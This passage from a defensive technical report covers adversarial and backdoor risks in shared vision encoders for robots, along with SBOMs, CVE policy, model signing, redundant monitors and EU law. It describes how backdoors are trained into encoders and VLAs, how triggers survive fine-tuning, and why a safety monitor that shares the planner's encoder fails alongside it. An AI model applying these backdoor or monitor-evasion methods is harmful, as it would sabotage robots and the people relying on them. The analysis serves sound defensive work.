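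The check that compares the camera's view with the arm's joints did better than the hardened encoder on the same benchmark. With an EDPA patch in view, OpenVLA completed 62% of tasks using the check and about 34% using the hardened encoder, although the two studies made their patches differently. The two defences could be combined, and hardening might help against patches that hide the target object without affecting how the model sees the arm.

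*RobustVLA* (2025) hardens the whole robot model, not just the encoder, by training it to withstand disturbances to both its inputs and its movements. It reports an average improvement of 13.2% over ordinary OpenVLA. The hardened model is based on π0 and runs about as fast. The disturbances are a broader category than adversarial patches, so the figure can't be compared with the results for EDPA.

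Whether a robot can use an existing hardened encoder depends on what its developers did with the original. LM-Nav uses OpenAI's ViT-L/14 unchanged, so FARE could replace it directly, though its operators would need to check that the lower accuracy on clean images didn't lead to more wrong landmarks. Replacing the encoder is harder in most robot models. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) describes SigLIP as the preferred alternative to CLIP in newer ones, and a hardened copy of OpenAI's CLIP can't replace SigLIP, so someone would have to harden SigLIP itself.

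Replacing the encoder is also difficult in OpenVLA because its developers fine-tuned the image encoders along with everything else, as *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) notes. The rest of the model therefore learned to interpret features that the public encoders don't produce. A hardened public SigLIP would imitate the original public SigLIP rather than OpenVLA's fine-tuned version. Schlarmann and colleagues suggest applying FARE to the encoder after training the whole model, and Xu and colleagues did essentially that.

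Such developers can therefore share the method but not the repaired file. Each must harden their own copy, using suitable images, and test the result. Anyone who later fine-tunes a hardened OpenVLA on ordinary robot recordings may also gradually remove the protection, because that training has no objective that preserves it.

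## Tracking, checking and backing up a shared encoder

A company can replace or harden an encoder only if it knows which of its products contain it. Suppose the company sells three robots. The first runs OpenAI's ViT-L/14 unchanged, the second uses a VLA whose developers fine-tuned SigLIP, and the third contains a VLM from an outside supplier. Researchers publish a pattern that makes OpenAI's encoder and several others misread almost any image. The company has to work out which robots are affected and how badly, warn the right people, replace the encoder and test the result.

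### Finding the robots that contain the encoder

A software bill of materials (SBOM) is a machine-readable list of the components in a product. In July 2026 the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, and its partners updated their guidance on what an SBOM should contain, in *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026). Australia's cyber security centre, ASD's ACSC (2026), which is one of the partners, notes that AI systems may need extra entries.

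The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) proposed such entries in May. Each entry lists the model's producer, version, hash (a digital fingerprint of the file), known weaknesses and any earlier model it derives from. It also links to vulnerability databases and gives measures of robustness, but the group sets no test method or minimum score. The list is voluntary, and the group warns that a bill of materials is not enough unless companies connect it to tools such as vulnerability scanners.

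Public documentation rarely contains enough information to fill in these entries. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, automatically generated bills of materials for 97,940 models on Hugging Face. The average completeness score was 54.31 out of 100. Every bill had the required fields, but these are basics such as the document's own serial number. Only 39% named a dataset, and only 211 bills meaningfully described the model. The software may have caused some of the gaps, since it left a few fields empty for every model. The score also counts filled fields without checking whether they are correct.

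*Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (Ajibode, 2026) reports that records of which model came from which are also incomplete. These gaps matter most for the second and third robots. A hash can find an exact copy of OpenAI's file in the first robot, but fine-tuning the encoder or packing it into a larger file changes the hash. Only a record of the model's origins or a comparison of the weights would then reveal the connection. If the supplier's encoder has no connection to OpenAI's but was trained in a similar way, no bill of materials will list it as affected, so the company has to test it.

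### Whether vulnerability databases accept flaws in weights

If the flaw were in ordinary software, the company would look it up in the CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) catalogue, which gives each publicly known vulnerability an identifier. Security specialists disagree about whether a weakness to adversarial images belongs in the catalogue.

CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates vulnerability disclosure, published a general note about the problem in March 2020. It attributed the weakness to training by gradient descent, not to any particular product, so it did not notify vendors. *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (Spring and Householder, 2021), by two of the note's four authors, explores what would happen if such flaws received CVE identifiers.

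NVIDIA, which publishes models itself, argues against assigning CVEs to models in *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models*. It says an identifier should help users find and fix a specific flaw. Every model is susceptible to adversarial inputs, so an entry for one model would only repeat a general fact. NVIDIA thinks the responsibility lies with the application that accepts the input, with a possible exception for weights that someone has deliberately backdoored. A working group on AI also told the CVE Board (2025) that most problems arise in applications, although the group's survey earlier that year had given mixed results (CVE Program, 2025).

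NVIDIA's test is sensible, but a published universal pattern comes closer to meeting it than the company acknowledges. The pattern works against particular encoders, users can test for it, and a hardened replacement exists for OpenAI's ViT-L/14. But the replacement is only a partial fix, so an entry that marked the problem as solved would be misleading.

The current rules leave room for either view. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), in force since 25 August, bar the organisations that assign identifiers from refusing one solely because a product uses AI. These organisations may treat a product modified to be malicious as a vulnerability. Products that share "vulnerable code" must share one identifier. This would suit a common encoder if weights count as code, which the rules leave unclear.

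Another rule covers products that are vulnerable because of how they use a component. If there is a secure way to use the component, each insecure product gets its own identifier. Otherwise, a single identifier covers them all. NVIDIA's position depends on developers being able to use a weak encoder securely. Input filters alone are little evidence that they can, since attackers who knew about the filters defeated most of them in earlier tests. A robot that never acts on the encoder's output alone might be a better example of secure use.

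Specialised databases do not yet fill the gap. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) counts 40 public vulnerability entries in the AI Vulnerability Database, all from 2022 and 2023.

The company therefore has to measure its own exposure. It can try the published pattern on all three robots, then compute new attacks using each robot's weights. For the robot with the fine-tuned SigLIP, the first test estimates the risk from attackers who have only public encoders, and the second estimates the risk if the robot's weights leak.

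### Warning people and testing a replacement

A robot company knows who bought its robots, but the publisher of an open encoder usually doesn't know who built products with it. A public warning is often the only way to reach those developers, and it works only if they know which encoder their products use.

Reporting a flaw to the encoder's publisher is easier, though not every vendor accepts reports of adversarial examples. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025), a study of AI vendors' disclosure policies, found that adversarial examples were in scope in 80% of cases, compared with 91% for flaws defined by traditional security goals.

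Replacing the encoder also affects anything the company calibrated on the old one. In the HomeRobot experiment, all the real goals and some of the wrong objects scored within 0.03 of CLIP's match threshold. A new encoder that lowered every score by 0.04 would make the robot ignore all its goals, and one that raised every score by 0.04 would make it accept some wrong objects. The company would also need to recalculate any embeddings stored in maps.

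The company should repeat its tests of ordinary tasks as well as its attack tests, because a hardened encoder can be less accurate in cluttered rooms. The attack tests need new images designed against the replacement encoder.

### What a valid signature proves

To sign a model, the publisher hashes its files and signs the hash with a private key (*Sentry*, 2025). Users can then check that they have the same files. Google (2025) describes the purpose as confirming that an application uses exactly the model that the developers created. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced a common tool for signing models in April 2025. NVIDIA has signed all the models it publishes in its own catalogue since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*.

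Signing helps only if someone checks the signature, and *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) reports that operators still have to set up this check by hand when servers download models. Users also often run a compressed copy that a third party made from the signed original. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) examined 198 popular repositories of compressed language models. None recorded the software environment that an outsider would need to recreate the files exactly and confirm that they came from the original weights.

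When Liu and Tsai supplied missing settings for four of the repositories, they reproduced seven of eight compressed files exactly. Better records would therefore solve much of the problem. Their sample contained language models, but anyone who distributes a compressed encoder could also fail to record its settings.

Even a perfect record proves only where a file came from:

| Problem | Does the signature check fail? | Possible remedy |
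|---|---|---|
| Someone replaces the weights after release | Yes | Restore the signed copy |
| The publisher signs and releases backdoored weights | No | Test for hidden triggers, or use another source |
| The authentic encoder misreads adversarial images | No | Harden the encoder, or add an independent check |

### Backdoors that downstream models inherit

In *BadEncoder* (2022), Jia, Liu and Gong showed how a backdoor in one encoder can spread to the classifiers that others build on it. Let f be the original encoder, f′ the backdoored one, and r a reference image chosen by the attacker, such as a stop sign. The attacker trains f′ so that

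f′(x with trigger) ≈ f(r) and f′(x) ≈ f(x)

for almost any image x. The trigger can be a small patch. A developer who builds a classifier on f′ sees normal results on ordinary images, but the classifier labels any image with the trigger as a stop sign. The researchers demonstrated this on OpenAI's CLIP, among other encoders.

By training the encoder this way, the attacker makes the premise of the shared-encoder argument nearly true. *Stealthy Backdoor Attack in Self-Supervised Learning Vision Encoders for Large Vision Language Models* (Liu and Zhang, 2025) extended the idea to VLMs. When the trigger was present, the VLMs described the attacker's chosen content more than 99% of the time.

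Fine-tuning weakened earlier backdoors in robot models. In *Inject Once Survive Later*, Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026) looked for parts of VLAs that fine-tuning hardly changes. The image encoder, the connecting layers and the language model changed 100 to 1,000 times less than the layers that produce movements and those that process the robot's own position. The researchers trained a backdoor into the stable parts only, using demonstrations in which an everyday object, such as a blue mug, was the trigger. They then fine-tuned the model on clean recordings, as a customer would.

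Their attack success rate multiplies two shares, the normal task success that the trigger destroys and the success that remains without the trigger. On one set of LIBERO tasks, an ordinary model succeeded 95.5% of the time whether or not the trigger object was there. The backdoored model succeeded 5.0% of the time with the trigger and 94.0% without it, which gives

(1 − 5.0/95.5) × (94.0/95.5) = 93.3%

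After clean fine-tuning, the average was 91.0% in simulation and 79.8% on a real arm, compared with 38.8% and 36.6% for an earlier backdoor, BadVLA. This measure counts spoiled tasks whether or not the robot makes the movement the attacker wanted, so it is better evidence of sabotage than of control.

If fine-tuning on robot tasks barely changes the encoder, even an encoder that nobody has tampered with probably keeps much of its weakness to adversarial images. That would help explain why a patch made on one version of OpenVLA still worked on fine-tuned copies.

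An attacker can also leave the robot's existing models unchanged and add another. In *TrojanRobot*, Wang, Pan and colleagues (2024) inserted a malicious VLM between a robot's planner and its vision system. When a compact disc was in view, the VLM changed an instruction to put rubbish in a bin into one to put the bin in the rubbish. The hashes of the original models would still match, so only a complete list of the system's components could reveal the extra model.

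### When two checks fail together

If the company can't fully repair an encoder, it can add a second check. Suppose a robot's planner misreads 10% of dangerous scenes, and a safety monitor misses 10% of them too. If their failures are independent, both fail in

0.10 × 0.10 = 1%

of the scenes. Now suppose the planner and the monitor use the same encoder, and that 80% of each one's failures come from it. They then fail together in 8% of scenes for that reason, and each fails in another 2% for reasons of its own. The total is about

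0.08 + 0.02 × 0.02 = 8.04%

Engineers call this a common-cause failure. The monitor has reduced dangerous errors from 10% to 8%, when the company may have expected 1%. A second monitor with the same encoder would hardly reduce them further. A much less accurate monitor that misses 30% of dangerous scenes, but fails independently, would reduce them to 3%.

An attacker increases the difference by choosing scenes that the planner misreads. In those scenes, the independent monitor still fails 10% of the time, but the monitor that shares the planner's encoder fails about 80% of the time. If altering a knife's handle gives the knife the same embedding as a cup, a monitor that uses the same encoder to check whether the robot is holding a knife will be wrong too.

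Lidar provides protection against collisions that doesn't depend on the camera. It measures distance with laser pulses, so a printed word or a pattern computed for CLIP does not affect it the way it affects CLIP. It can stop a robot from hitting a person the camera system has missed, but only if it can trigger a stop by itself. If its readings go into a larger model that relies mostly on the camera, the misleading image may still determine what the robot does. Lidar also can't show whether the robot has picked up the right medicine bottle.

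Joint sensors provide independent information about the arm's position, but not about the objects around it. Comparing the sensor readings with the camera's view is only a partly independent check, because it still uses the encoder's features.

A second vision model may be less independent of the first than it appears, especially if it is another CLIP-type encoder. A model trained without captions, such as DINOv2, is a better choice against attacks that use written words in an image, but it may still share other weaknesses with the first model.

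The same problem occurs in ordinary software. In a 1986 experiment, Knight and Leveson had 27 programmers write separate programs for the same task. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than independence would predict, partly because different programmers made similar mistakes. A robot maker should therefore count joint failures instead of assuming independence. If the planner and the monitor each fail on 100 of 1,000 attacked scenes, and both fail on the same 60, the joint failure rate is 6%, not the 1% expected if they failed independently.

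### One well-tested encoder or many different ones

Economists and computer scientists study the same issue across whole industries and call it algorithmic monoculture. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) proves that firms using a common algorithm to rank job applicants can make worse decisions overall, even when the algorithm is more accurate than each firm's own judgement, because they lose the benefit of independent opinions.

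Sharing a component does not always make systems fail alike. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani et al., 2022) found that sharing training data reliably made systems more likely to fail the same people. Results for shared pretrained models were mixed and depended on how developers had adapted the models, which fits the differences between robots with frozen and fine-tuned encoders.

Users who share an encoder can together pay for better testing than any one of them could afford. If ten robot makers each train their own encoder, and each has a 5% chance of a serious attack in a given year, an average of 0.5 companies are affected per year. The chance that all ten are affected in the same year is about one in ten trillion if attacks are independent. A shared, better-tested encoder might lower the chance of a serious attack to 1% and the average to 0.1 companies per year, but the chance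 that all ten are affected together would rise to 1%. That trade may be worth making for vacuum cleaners but not for hospital robots that have no substitute.

The case for sharing an encoder depends on someone testing it and distributing the repairs. OpenAI's model cards treat deployed use of CLIP as out of scope, so CLIP's popularity doesn't guarantee that anyone maintains it for robots. Open-source maintainers already struggle with the volume of vulnerability reports. At a forum in July 2026, participants called on organisations that depend on these maintainers to contribute money, expertise and patches, according to the CVE Program's *CVE AI Conference Meeting Notes* (2026). The case for sharing is therefore stronger for an encoder with a funded maintainer than for the original CLIP.

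### Legal duties in December 2026

The main reference from NIST, the US standards agency, is *Adversarial Machine Learning: A Taxonomy and Terminology of Attacks and Mitigations* (2025), which is voluntary. It distinguishes evasion, in which an attacker alters the input to a trained model, from poisoning, in which the attacker interferes with training. It discusses adversarial training as a defence against evasion and warns that greater robustness can reduce ordinary accuracy.

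Article 15 of the EU's AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to ensure an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, including, where appropriate, measures against poisoned pretrained components and adversarial examples. It therefore covers both a backdoored encoder and an authentic one with an inherited weakness. Under the article, backups are one way to achieve robustness, but they do not have to be independent of the main system.

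The National Law Review reports that an amendment postponing these duties entered into force on 27 July 2026. According to the trade association Leaseurope, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems and from 2 August 2028 to those embedded in products. The amendment's full title, given in Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), shows that it also changes the EU's Machinery Regulation, so robot makers need to check which law will set the requirements for their machines.

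The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers most products with software and a data connection, whether or not they count as high-risk AI. Under the text adopted in 2024, its main duties apply from 11 December 2027. Manufacturers will have to draw up a software bill of materials, handle vulnerabilities during a support period and sell products without known exploitable vulnerabilities. The Act counts a vulnerability as exploitable if an attacker could use it effectively under practical operating conditions. An adversarial pattern that reliably stops a real robot arm would probably qualify, even without a CVE identifier, but one that works only in a simulator might not.

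The Act's reporting duties began earlier, on 11 September 2026. A manufacturer that learns of an actively exploited vulnerability in its product must send an early warning to the authorities within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72. It must also inform affected users. A research paper alone does not trigger these deadlines, because active exploitation means an attacker has used the flaw against someone's system without permission.

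For an open encoder, most of the responsibility falls on the company that sells the robot. The AI Act requires component suppliers to help providers of high-risk systems under a written agreement, but it exempts suppliers who publish their components under a free and open-source licence, unless the component is a general-purpose AI model. The Cyber Resilience Act largely exempts open-source software that its developers supply outside a commercial activity, and sets lighter duties for organisations that support such software for commercial use.

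The manufacturer must check the open components it builds into its product. If it finds a vulnerability in one, it must report the vulnerability to the maintainer and deal with it in its own product. If it develops a fix, it must also share the relevant code or documentation with the maintainer, who could then pass the fix on to other users of the same encoder.
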